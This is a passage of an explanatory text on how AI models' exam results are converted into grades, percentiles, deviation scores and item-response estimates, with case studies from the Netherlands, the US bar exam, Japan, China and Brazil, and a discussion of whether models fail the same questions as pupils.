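The simplest way to convert a score is to look up the grade in the exam board's own table, as in the recalculation of the DeepMind result. *System 2 Thinking in OpenAI's o1-Preview Model* (de Winter, Dodou and Eisma, 2024), a study from Delft University of Technology, tested models on the Dutch national exam in Mathematics B, which carries 76 marks. The models received only the text of the questions, without the figures, and one of the researchers marked the answers with the official key. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 76 on the 2023 paper, 74 on a second attempt, and 71 on the 2024 paper. On the Dutch scale from 1 to 10, these scores earned grades of 10.0, 9.9 and 9.7. A linear conversion would have given 9.8 and 9.4 for the last two, so the grades can't be worked out from percentages alone.

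This conversion assumes that the boundaries were set for the questions the model answered. OpenAI did not meet this condition when it tested GPT-4 on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school pupils take in single subjects for a grade from 1 to 5. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the written questions dated from 2022, but the conversion came from calculators on a study website that used point values from 2019 and 2020. Using boundaries from another sitting can easily change a grade. On Edexcel's linear Higher papers, 55 marks out of 200 was a C in November 2012 and a D in March 2013.

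Even the right table has the weakness described earlier. Examiners set the boundaries to suit how hard the paper is for pupils, which may differ from how hard it is for a model.

### The percentile

A percentile skips the examiners' judgement and counts candidates. On the 2024 Dutch paper, GPT-4o scored 60 out of 76, and 11,702 of the 13,134 candidates scored that or less, so its percentile was

100 × 11,702 / 13,134 ≈ 89.1

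These are the percentiles that de Winter and colleagues give:

| Model and paper | Marks out of 76 | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2023, first attempt | 66 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4o, 2023, second attempt | 62 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 60 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview, 2024 | 71 | 97.8 |
| o1-mini, 2024 | 72 | 98.3 |

GPT-4o's two attempts at the 2023 paper used identical questions and settings. Chance alone moved it past about 500 of the 16,414 pupils.

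A percentile can mislead readers who don't know who the other candidates were. Mathematics B belongs to the highest level of Dutch secondary education, and only about 45% of pupils at that level take it, mostly those who lean towards science. The 89.1st percentile of this group is a much better result than the 89.1st percentile of all Dutch 18-year-olds would be.

The same difference in marks can also be worth many percentile points in one part of a distribution and few in another. In *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023), GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly on an exam for trainee plastic surgeons, which put it at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees. GPT-4 answered 78% correctly, which put it at the 97th. If the trainees' marks followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, their standard deviation was only about 7 percentage points, so near the middle one percentage point was worth five or six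 percentile points. At the top of the Dutch distribution, o1-mini and o1-preview were one mark out of 76 apart, which was worth half a percentile point.

When a scale has few steps, many candidates can share a grade, so that grade covers a wide range of percentiles. GPT-3.5's grade of 3 in AP Physics 2, for example, covers the 30th to the 66th percentile. OpenAI's table correctly reports both ends of the range.

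### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's table covers more than 30 tests, and an appendix explains most of the working. For most multiple-choice sections, OpenAI developed its method on one exam before running a second exam once for the final score. GPT-4 answered each written question once. One or two outside contractors experienced in marking such essays graded the formal essays, and OpenAI graded the other written answers by the official guidelines. An unfinished version of GPT-4 from February 2023 produced the written answers, while a version from March did most of the multiple-choice sections. Many of the overall scores therefore combine results from two versions.

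OpenAI then put the scores on each exam's own scale. For the multiple-choice sections of the GRE, a test for entry to graduate school, it used

scaled score = 130 + 40 × (share of right answers)

GPT-4's score of 163 in the quantitative section meant it got 82.5% of the questions right. OpenAI looked up the percentile, about the 80th, in the most recent published distribution of candidates' scores.

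Outside collaborators at Casetext, a legal technology company, and Stanford University's CodeX centre tested GPT-4 on the bar exam. It scored 298 out of 400, with 158 from multiple choice and 140 from essays and practical writing tasks. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile, or the top 10% of test takers.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found no source for that percentile in OpenAI's report. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The collaborators' draft paper mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration", and a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The middle score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July.

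Martínez worked out GPT-4's position in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates because nobody publishes those distributions. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed a normal curve with the official mean of 287.6. He got the standard deviation from the pass rate in New York:

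σ = (c − μ) / z

Here c is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on a standard normal curve below which the share of failing candidates lies. His percentiles imply a standard deviation, σ, of about 35. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 62nd percentile.

To compare the model with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That was about 31% of the first-time candidates:

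(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

(His abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, the value for a score of 300 in his conversion table.) The estimate combines a national mean with one state's pass rate, so it could be off by several points, but hardly by enough to raise the result back to the 90th percentile.

Martínez also questioned the essay score of 140. The markers were lawyers who weren't trained to mark the bar exam, they compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland instead of using the official guidelines, and at first they knew whose work they were marking. If the true essay score were 9 points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but found that it depended on the prompt. GPT-4 would have scored about 150 (the 64th percentile of first-time candidates) with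 a bare instruction to answer the question, and about 164 (the 87th) with worked examples and a carefully designed prompt.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion about the percentile. Their main result, that GPT-4 passed, is not in much doubt, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. The claim that it scored in the "top 10% of test takers" is much harder to defend, because few readers would take "test takers" to mean a group made up largely of people who had failed before. The people who passed are the right group for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers. Even then the percentile needs caution, because candidates have no strong reason to aim above the pass mark.

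### The deviation score

Japanese schools report mock exam results as a deviation score, which takes account of the average and the spread of candidates' marks:

deviation score = 50 + 10 × (x − μ) / σ

An average candidate gets 50, and one who is a standard deviation above the average gets 60. The Todai Robot Project reported its results this way, for example in a press release, the National Institute of Informatics' *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016). In 2016 its programs scored 525 out of 950 on a mock version of the national university entrance test. The average was 437.8 and the deviation score 57.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 123:

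50 + 10 × (525 − 437.8) / 123 ≈ 57.1

The same press release gives the national average as 454.8, which would lower the result to 55.7, but 454.8 is the sum of the averages for the eight papers. The right average for a total is 437.8, which appears to be the average total of the 120,582 candidates who sat all eight papers, out of 264,604 who took the mock exam.

Deviation scores allow for changes in difficulty. Fujitsu (2015), which worked on the maths programs, reported 75 marks and a deviation score of 64.0 on one of the two maths papers in 2015. The programs scored 70 on the 2016 version of that paper, but their deviation score fell to 57.8 because the candidates' average had risen from 45.5 to 54.4.

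A deviation score can be converted into a percentile only if the marks roughly follow a normal curve. *The Limits of AI* (Kuwahara, 2018) put the robot in the top 20% of final-year pupils. On a normal curve, its deviation score of 57.1 is in the top 24%, and that ranking covers only those who chose to sit that mock exam.

Deviation scores can be misleading when the distribution of marks is skewed. On one question in a mock exam for the University of Tokyo, the robot got all 20 marks while the candidates averaged 1.1, which gave it a deviation score of 99.7. If marks were normally distributed, about one candidate in three million would do as well. But only 662 people sat the paper, and the published figures are consistent with up to about 25 of them also getting full marks.

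Readers also can't tell from a deviation score how much help the candidate had. In the national mock exam, people corrected part of the programs' reading of the maths questions. With this help, the two maths scores were 70 and 59, both above average. Without it, both were 43, or deviation scores of about 44 and 48. People also translated the physics questions into a form the machine could process. In some subjects, several teams competed and the best result counted as the robot's.

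Marking could make a similar difference. On a 2015 University of Tokyo mock exam in maths for humanities applicants, the robot scored 12 out of 80 for its results alone, which gave it a deviation score of 41.4. With full marks for working, it would have scored 39, for a deviation score of 59.2.

The project never reached the University of Tokyo's entry standard. But Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that a Japanese company tested ChatGPT on the university's real 2026 papers and said it outscored every human candidate.

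### Scaling part of a test up to the whole

When a model can't attempt every question, researchers sometimes scale up its score on the rest:

estimated total = marks earned × (marks on the whole test / marks on the part attempted)

GeoS, a system from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, answered SAT geometry questions by combining the text with the diagram. On 55 official questions it got 27 right and one wrong, and left 27 blank. The quarter-mark penalty for the wrong answer brought its score to 26.75 out of 55, or 49%. The University of Washington's *AI system solves SAT geometry questions* (2015) extrapolated this to the entire maths test and gave a score of about 500 out of 800, the average that year.

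The calculation assumes that GeoS would do as well on algebra and statistics as on geometry, although it was a geometry program. If geometry made up a quarter of the test's 54 marks and GeoS earned nothing elsewhere, its total would be about 6.6 marks instead of 26. The announcement's other comparison, with an average pupil on geometry questions, is more reasonable, though it would need pupils' results on those 55 questions.

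A milder case comes from *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, in which Arora, Singh and Mausam gave GPT-4 the 2023 paper for JEE Advanced. They left out the 37 questions with images. GPT-4 scored 49 out of 229 on the other 65, which they scaled up to the full 360 marks:

49 × 360 / 229 ≈ 77

The top 20% of candidates scored about 70 or more and the top 10% about 97 or more, so the researchers placed GPT-4 between the 80th and 90th percentiles. They stated that they assumed the omitted questions were on average as difficult as the others. But even if those questions were equally difficult for people, GPT-4 would also have to cope with the images. To reach 70, it needed at least 21 of the 131 missing marks, or 16%, compared with the 21% it earned on the text questions. Even a modest weakness with images would therefore have put it below the 80th percentile. With no marks for the omitted questions,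 its total would have been 49 out of 360.

### Electives that depend on rank

In the version of China's gaokao that 23 provinces use, candidates take Chinese, maths and a foreign language, then either physics or history, and then two of chemistry, biology, politics and geography (China Daily, 2025). However careful the marking, an 80 in chemistry and an 80 in geography may represent very different achievements. According to Wyatt's Notes, an unsigned online guide, provinces therefore convert the marks in the two subjects chosen from the group of four by the candidate's rank in the province, but use the raw mark for physics or history.

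The usual approach is to divide candidates into bands by rank and give each band a fixed range of scaled scores. Within a band, a straight line can do the conversion, as with uniform marks. To illustrate, suppose that the top 15% of candidates get scaled scores from 86 to 100. If their raw marks in chemistry run from 70 to 98, a raw mark of 90 becomes

86 + (90 − 70) / (98 − 70) × (100 − 86) = 96

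If their raw marks run from 86 to 100, it becomes 90.

Zhang (2018), in *The Improvement of Percentile Band Score*, treats these scores as a simplified kind of standard score. They help make subjects comparable and totals meaningful, but they have also had undesirable effects on teaching. A model isn't a candidate in any province, so it has no rank or official scaled score. Researchers can find where its raw mark would have fallen if they have the province's conversion table for that year. Without the table, a total that includes raw marks in these subjects is on a different scale from the candidates' totals and the universities' entry scores.

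Rescaling affects the gaokao totals that AI companies publish. ByteDance's science total, for example, included biology and chemistry, both of which provinces rescale. A fair comparison also requires choosing the electives in advance, as pupils must, because a developer who tests a model on every subject and then picks the best combination has an advantage over them.

The province matters for the total as well. The British Council warns that the same score may not be equivalent in two provinces. In *Gaokao Tier 1 Scores 2025* (2025), AUT, a New Zealand university, lists first-tier score lines of 521 for Shandong and 592 for Zhejiang. A total of 560 would be 39 points above Shandong's line and 32 points below Zhejiang's.

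### Near full marks

All these conversions become less informative as a model approaches full marks. On the 2023 Dutch paper, 24 pupils scored 76, 30 scored 75 and 40 scored 74. o1-preview scored 76, tying for first place with those 24 pupils, but its second attempt scored 74, which put it behind 54 pupils. Its official grade fell only from 10.0 to 9.9 and its percentile from 100 to 99.7.

The difference was largely luck. De Winter and colleagues asked o1-preview three of the questions another 20 times each, and it got them right 12, 14 and 15 times. If the attempts were independent and it always answered the other 16 questions correctly, its chance of a perfect paper was

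0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. A perfect score on one attempt did not mean that the model had mastered the paper. On the 2024 paper, it lost a mark for giving 0.683 or 0.681 where the answer was 0.682, and near the top such a slip can cost dozens of places.

A deviation score also has a ceiling, though a less obvious one. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports two results on Japan's 2019 entrance test. The system scored 185 out of 200 with its developers' special techniques, a deviation score of 64.1, and 154 without them, a deviation score of 57.0. These figures imply an average of about 123 and a standard deviation of about 44, so a perfect score would have given a deviation score of only about 67.5.

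Models reach the top of a coarse grade scale even earlier. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got a 5 in AP Psychology, so the grade doesn't show whether the newer model was better. To tell strong models apart, researchers need harder papers or enough repeated attempts to measure how often each model fails.

### Letters without a table

In June 2026 Scientific American reported a "C–" for AI on research problems. No exam board has set grade boundaries for such problems, and no group of candidates has sat them under common conditions, so nobody can say how many more solutions would raise the C– to a C. The letter is a figure of speech for a mediocre performance, and it cannot be compared with a C at GCSE or used to measure progress.

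Aristo's A at least followed a recognisable classroom rule, though that rule takes no account of how hard the questions are.

### A procedure for a defensible conversion

1. Choose one complete examination before running the model, with all its papers from the same session and, where there are tiers, the same tier. Choose any optional subjects at this point too.

2. Check that the official boundaries or the distribution of candidates' marks are available for that session. Without them, report marks and stop there.

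3. Give the model the questions as the candidates saw them, including the figures, and allow it only the aids they had. If people have to describe a diagram or reword a question, record every change.

4. Develop the prompt on other papers. Then fix the model version, the settings and the number of attempts, and count every attempt. Five attempts at the whole paper are enough to reveal a large variation, though not to measure it precisely.

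5. Have trained examiners apply the official mark scheme to the full working, without knowing which scripts are the model's. The researchers behind *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) copied ChatGPT's answers onto exam sheets for this purpose. When they later tested GPT-4, the markers knew which script was the model's, and the researchers said so beside its 24 marks out of 40.

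6. Give no marks for questions the model did not attempt. An estimate for the whole paper can stand beside this total if it comes with a range and the assumption behind it.

7. Convert each attempt separately, using the boundaries for that session, and state how many marks it was from the grades above and below. Averaging the grades would hide a model that moves between a B and a D.

8. For a percentile or deviation score, name the comparison group, its size and the year. Give the range where candidates are tied, and give the mean and standard deviation with any deviation score. If two groups are equally reasonable, publish the result for both.

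9. If the model is within a few marks of the maximum, say that the paper is too easy to measure it. Report which questions it failed over all the attempts, and use a harder paper to compare it with other strong models.

10. Beside the grade, print the raw mark and the maximum, the results by question or topic, the spread between attempts, the exact model version, and the date of the paper alongside the end of the model's training data. Add the prompt, any help or omissions, who marked the answers, and the table used for the conversion. Publish the answers themselves if copyright allows, so that others can mark them again.

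Much of this could be reported in two sentences, as in this example for the last of the Dutch results: "GPT-4o scored 60 out of 76 on the Mathematics B exam of May 2024, in one attempt and without the figures. Of the 13,134 candidates, 89.1% scored 60 or less."

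## Do models fail where pupils fail?

Even a careful conversion produces only a total and a grade. A pupil's grade also indicates which questions the pupil probably got right, because pupils with the same total tend to get the same questions right. A teacher whose new pupil got a C in maths can assume that the pupil can add whole numbers and will struggle with the hardest algebra. The same assumptions are safe for a model only if models tend to fail the same questions as pupils.

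Saxton and colleagues expected that even a network good enough to excel in unseen examinations would probably make different errors from schoolchildren. Their own model's mistakes on 17 × 4 and the sum of seven ones fit that expectation. They had no good explanation for the wrong sum, but one guess was that the model added parts of the list separately and could line the parts up only if the numbers differed.

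The same model correctly answered at least 90% of questions that involved only adding and subtracting, or only multiplying and dividing, but about half of those that mixed all four operations with brackets. It also did poorly at finding prime factors, which people find hard too. When asked for the prime factors of 235,232,673, it answered 3, 11, 13, 19, 23 and 1,487. Three of these are correct, but the six numbers multiply to 278,772,351, and a pupil with a calculator could quickly find the mistake.

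### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Odd examples are easy to collect, and pupils produce them too. Item response theory offers a way to measure how odd a whole set of answers is. It is a family of statistical models that estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

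Here P is the chance of a right answer, and θ and b are the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

Suppose two candidates answer four questions:

| Question | Difficulty b | Chance of a right answer if θ = 0 | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 88% | right | wrong |
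| 2 | −1 | 73% | right | wrong |
| 3 | 1 | 27% | wrong | right |
| 4 | 2 | 12% | wrong | right |

Both have two right answers. In the Rasch model the estimated ability depends only on the total, so both get θ = 0, the ability at which the four chances add up to 2. But their patterns are far from equally likely:

A: 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 ≈ 0.41

B: 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.12 ≈ 0.001

If pupils follow the model, 80% of those with exactly two right answers will have A's pattern and about one in 500 will have B's, whatever their ability. This is why a pupil's total is so informative. Someone who knows only that she got two questions right can make a good guess at which two.

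### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how far one candidate's answers depart from the expected pattern. One of the oldest, G, counts the pairs of questions in which the candidate got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. G is 0 for A and 4 for B. The largest possible count depends on the candidate's total score, so a version called G* divides G by that maximum and ranges from 0 to 1.

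Another statistic, outfit, compares each answer x (1 if right, 0 if wrong) with its predicted chance:

outfit = (1/n) × Σ (x − P)² / (P(1 − P))

Outfit has an expected value of 1. Song and Hong (2026) explain this in *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, though for the outfit of questions rather than candidates. A high value means that the answers are surprising, and a very low one means that they are more regular than the model predicts. A's outfit is 0.25 and B's is about 5.

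Four questions are too few for real use, and 20 is a common minimum. A high value also doesn't indicate its cause. The candidate may have guessed, cheated or missed half the lessons, or may have a learning disability.

### Chatbots among pupils

In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) used person fit to look for cheating with chatbots. They had the answers of 931 high school pupils to 22 multiple-choice chemistry questions, and of more than 4,800 applicants to 20 quantitative questions from a university entrance test. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer each test 20 times and mixed these answers with the human ones, so that one chatbot's answers made up 5% of each set.

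On both tests, all four statistics were significantly higher for every chatbot than for people. The chatbots also differed from one another, so there was no single machine pattern. When chatbots made up 25% of the candidates, most of the differences between chatbots and people disappeared. The statistics take the order of difficulty from the candidates' answers, so a large group of chatbots changes what counts as normal.

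However, the results are evidence about only three chatbots on two short tests, because 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent candidates. Both tests also contained figures, so a chatbot that couldn't read a diagram would fail some easy questions for that reason alone.

An earlier study by Ben Sorenson and Ken Hanson found the same kind of difference in chemistry exams. According to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used*, ChatGPT sometimes got every easier question wrong and every hard one right, which is candidate B's pattern. They could detect ChatGPT use with nearly 100% accuracy, but they tested only GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than today's models.

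*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) examines the questions rather than the candidates. A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. This analysis is more useful for interpreting a grade than a single misfit score because it shows which questions cause the misfit.

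### Marks and difficulty on the gaokao

In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested models on China's 2024 university entrance papers. They used open models released before the examination, along with GPT-4o. Fifty-four experienced examiners marked the written answers without knowing that a machine had produced them. If the models had behaved as the Rasch formula predicts, their share of the marks would have fallen steadily as the questions got harder.

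Question difficulty barely predicted the models' marks. The Rasch curve had an R² of about −0.23, which is worse than predicting the average mark for every question (0 on this measure, where 1 is a perfect fit). The models scored about the same on hard questions as on easy ones, and their scores varied widely among questions of similar difficulty.

The result is striking but weaker than it looks, because Lei and colleagues rated the questions' difficulty without using pupils' results. They combined experts' judgements with ratings that models produced by comparing questions in pairs. Experts often misjudge which questions pupils will find hard, as Ofqual found with maths papers. Without pupils' marks on the same questions, nobody can tell whether the models struggle with different questions from pupils or the difficulty ratings are inaccurate.

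Chance also limits how well the formula can fit. In the four-question example, even a candidate who followed it exactly would have an R² of about 0.40 on individual answers marked right or wrong. A negative R² is still well below that.

Lei and colleagues then measured difficulty by the length of the reasoning that OpenAI's o1 wrote for each question, and R² rose to 0.10. This fits the idea that models have their own order of difficulty, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

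They also report that examiners gave inconsistent marks to the models' answers in over 32% of cases. But they counted a mark as inconsistent if it was more than one standard deviation from the mean, and on a bell curve about 32% of marks are that far from the mean anyway.

### What an odd pattern does to an ENEM score

At GCSE, candidates A and B would get the same grade if the four questions carried equal marks. In Brazil they would not. The ENEM, the country's main university entrance examination, has 45 multiple-choice questions in each of four sections, and the testing agency scores them with a three-parameter model:

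P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The extra parameters are a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c, the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly. The scale has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, according to *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023).

Suppose the four questions above each had a = 2 and c = 0.2, which might suit a question with five options. The agency's method averages all possible abilities, weighted by how likely each is, and puts A's ability at about −0.07 and B's at about −1.68. If θ = 0 corresponds to 500 points, A gets 493 and B gets 332. B gets little credit for the hard questions because someone who fails the easy ones probably guessed the hard ones. A candidate of average ability (θ = 0) has a 21% chance of getting question 4 right, and about 92% of those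 right answers would be lucky guesses.

Real candidates seldom lose so much. *Cognitive Endurance* reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between the official score and the share of right answers, so counting right answers would put most candidates in nearly the same order.

Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, applied the official question parameters to ten models. In human sciences, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both got 44 of the 45 questions right, but o3-mini's estimated ability was 50 points higher (2.46 against 1.96), apparently because they missed different questions. In natural sciences, GPT-4o got 36 questions right and DeepSeek R1 got 30, but GPT-4o's estimated ability was only two points higher (1.74 against 1.72).

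Their best-known comparison, between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, needs more care because it treats the ENEM's four sections as one test, whereas the ENEM scores each separately. Over the whole examination, R1 got 75.4% right and GPT-4o 74.9%, but R1's estimated ability was lower, at 1.27 against 1.73. The average of the four separate estimates puts R1 ahead, by 1.44 to 1.28. GPT-4o did very badly in maths, with 30% right against R1's 68%, and pooling the sections hides much of that.

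It is also debatable whether a model should lose points for failing easy questions and passing hard ones. When a pupil does this, guessing is a sensible explanation. But a model might have solved the hard questions properly and misread a description of a picture in the easy ones, in which case the formula underrates it. Even a score calculated by the official method therefore depends on an assumption about how pupils get hard questions right.

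Wrong answers can also be compared, since pupils who make the same mistake often choose the same wrong option. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Brazilian model MariTalk gave to each option with the choices of ENEM candidates, divided into eight groups by socioeconomic background. None of the models resembled any of the groups.

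The models came closest to people in maths and natural sciences, where they also did worst. An unsure model spreads its probability over several options, much as a large group of pupils spreads its answers. A model can therefore look more human simply because it is weaker, and this may partly explain the early results that seemed to show models and pupils finding the same questions hard.

### Results that looked human

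Dao and Le (2023), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Mathematical Reasoning and Problem Solving*, gave ChatGPT 250 multiple-choice maths questions from Vietnam's high school graduation examination, from the years 2019 to 2023. Its results fell steeply from the easiest level to the hardest:

| Level | Questions | Right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 103 | 85 | 83% |
| Comprehension | 77 | 48 | 62% |
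| Application | 41 | 11 | 27% |
| High application | 29 | 3 | 10% |

This looks like candidate A. At the third level, ChatGPT did no better than guessing among the four options, and at the fourth it got 3 questions right, fewer than the 7 or so expected from guessing.

But Dao and Le based the levels on the kind of thinking a question requires, not on pupils' results. Even at the easiest level, knowledge, ChatGPT got only 12 of 24 questions right on derivatives and their applications, where many questions had graphs or tables it couldn't see. It got 73 of 79 (92%) on all other topics together. A pupil can see the graph and may find the question easier because of it.

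A Chinese study, *CMATH* (Wei, Luan and colleagues, 2023), found a similar decline on about 1,700 word problems from the six years of primary school, with a pass mark of 60%. GPT-4 passed every year. ChatGPT passed the first four years and failed the last two, and more than half of the ten models failed even the first year. In America, *MathFish* (Lucy, August and colleagues, 2024) sorted a well-known set of word problems by the grade in which pupils learn the skills they require, and found that models did worse on problems from higher grades.

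School year is a doubtful measure of difficulty, since a first-year question may be as hard for a six-year-old as a sixth-year question is for a twelve-year-old. Later problems also take more steps. In CMATH the average rises from 1.3 in the first year to 3.0 in the sixth. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would solve about 87% of problems with 1.3 steps and 73% of those with three. Its scores would therefore be lower in later school years even if it resembled pupils in no other way.

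These results show that roughly the same questions are hard for models and pupils. A graduation question that combines several ideas is harder for both than one that asks for a formula. But a model's average score over dozens of questions can fall smoothly as difficulty rises even if the model fails particular questions that most pupils get right, as it did with the graphs.

### Question by question

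Recent studies look at individual questions and measure their difficulty from real candidates' results. The most detailed is *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025), which uses 549 questions on reading, history and economics from a US national assessment and 504 reading questions from Cambridge's tests for learners of English. For each question, it compares the share of people who answered correctly with the probability that a model gave to the correct option.

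Researchers tested 18 open models of very different sizes, correlating the probability each model gave the right answer with how easy the question was for people. The match was best on an intermediate English reading test, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Even at 0.56, difficulty for people accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the model's probabilities. Most other sets of questions showed weaker correlations. On some fourth-grade history questions, the correlation was negative for some models, which means they were surer of the right answer when more pupils got it wrong. Larger models did not match people's order of difficulty any better than small ones.

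Säuberli and colleagues give a human correlation of nearly 1 for comparison, but they averaged the answers of many pupils to get it. A single pupil's answers would match far less well. In the four-question example, a candidate who follows the Rasch model exactly has an expected correlation of about 0.63. Compared with that, a neural model's correlation of 0.56 is fairly ordinary, but a negative correlation is unusual.

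The models in that study were all small enough to run on a researcher's own machines, and they answered with a single letter and no working. The evidence was still mixed in 2026, when *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* concluded from earlier work that the order of difficulty of questions can be much the same for models as for people, but that the similarity varies widely between subjects and tests. Song and Hong report that Liu and colleagues placed models on a scale based on people's answers to algebra questions and found that the models' abilities covered a narrower range than people's. A collection of models is therefore a poor substitute for a class with strong and weak pupils.

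Stronger models are also not necessarily better at judging what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), researchers asked models to label the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 did best, while the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were for test takers. The study tested the models' judgement rather than their own mistakes, but a model that answers nearly every exam question correctly makes few mistakes that could indicate which questions are hard.

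### When few mistakes are left

The Vietnamese and Chinese results are for models from 2023, and current models do far better on school papers. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had correctly answered all 45 human sciences questions and 84% of the maths questions on the ENEM in Taschetto and Fileto's test. In 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks on the English reading and maths questions of South Korea's entrance examination.

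A candidate who gets everything right has no pattern of mistakes to measure, so G is 0 for both a gifted pupil and a machine that would fail a simpler question the examiners didn't ask. Just below full marks, G depends on very few answers. With one mistake in 45 questions, G is 0 if the mistake was on the hardest question and 44 if it was on the easiest.

So the mismatch may remain, but ordinary exam papers can no longer reveal it in the strongest models, especially because examiners leave out the obvious questions that Davis wanted and that some of these models still fail.

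### What this means for a converted grade

A GCSE grade depends on the total mark, so a model that scores enough for a C has earned a C on that paper, even if its pattern of right and wrong answers is odd. But the grade doesn't describe the model's abilities as it would a pupil's. A teacher can be fairly sure that a pupil with a C will manage the easy questions, while a model with the same total may have lost marks on those and gained them on the hard ones.

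The evidence so far suggests that questions that are harder for pupils tend to be harder for models too, but there are often exceptions, which vary from model to model. It is much less certain how far models deviate from this pattern compared with individual pupils, because most studies compare a model with the average of thousands of people, which hides how much individuals deviate from it.

To answer this question for a particular model, researchers would need its mark on every question of several complete papers, over repeated attempts, and the marks of individual pupils on the same questions. They could then compare the model's G* with that of pupils who had the same total. If the model's G* fell within the middle 95% of those pupils' values, its pattern of marks would be unremarkable. If not, the researchers could test for differential item functioning to find which topics or formats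 were responsible.

A single exam paper would have too few questions to estimate precisely how strongly difficulty for pupils correlates with difficulty for a model. With 40 questions, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.70. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 either side would take about 220 questions.

Brazil publishes its ENEM candidates' anonymous answers and the official parameters every year, so researchers could already do much of this.

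## What a result says about unseen papers

Saxton and colleagues ended their discussion of the 40 GCSE questions by suggesting that an ordinary neural network might be able to "excel at unseen exams" if developers used the exam syllabus to generate the training questions and the network could also take in diagrams. They added that its errors and its ability to generalise would probably still differ from a pupil's.

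People who quote a model's exam result may mean only that the model can do that paper. More often they mean that it could also do next year's paper in the same series, or other work that needs the same knowledge. A pupil's grade is some evidence for all three claims, but each claim about a model needs separate evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that a model can do the particular paper it was tested on. This takes a complete paper, proper marking and several attempts. The claim holds however the model got its answers, even if it had memorised the mark scheme, though that would help it little with the next paper.

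### Degrees of newness

Saxton and colleagues made sure that nearly all their test questions were new to the model. Their program drew the test questions from so wide a range that no particular question had a probability above one in a hundred million. With 2 million training questions of each type, the share of test questions that had also appeared in training was at most

10⁻⁸ × 2 × 10⁶ = 0.02

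or 2%. The Transformer's 76% is a score on new questions, but of types it had practised at enormous length.

They also generated questions with larger numbers, more numbers or more steps than the training questions. The Transformer got 50% of these right, and the recurrent network that had scored 58% on the familiar types got 42%. Results varied widely between question types. The models coped with adding larger numbers than those in training, but failed completely at adding more than ten numbers, the most in any training question, whereas a pupil who can add ten numbers can also add twelve.

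The Transformer scored 35% on the 40 GCSE questions. With so few questions, chance could just about explain the difference between 35% and 50%. The fall from 76% to 50% is more informative, because the same program generated both sets of questions in the same style, so unfamiliar wording can't explain it. Repeated questions could have raised the 76% by only a fraction of a point.

Saxton and colleagues suggested keeping the generated questions to check future models that attempted real examinations. Developers could use them to test one skill at a time, as programmers test the parts of a program separately.

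### When the questions are in the training data

Few developers of modern language models could give a 2% guarantee, because they train their models on much of the web, where past papers, mark schemes and worked solutions are easy to find. Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them.

How much it raises a score depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model would get a share p of the questions right by itself, and has also memorised the answers to a share c of them. If the memorised questions are as hard as the rest, its score is

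s = c + (1 − c)p

and contamination has added

s − p = c(1 − p)

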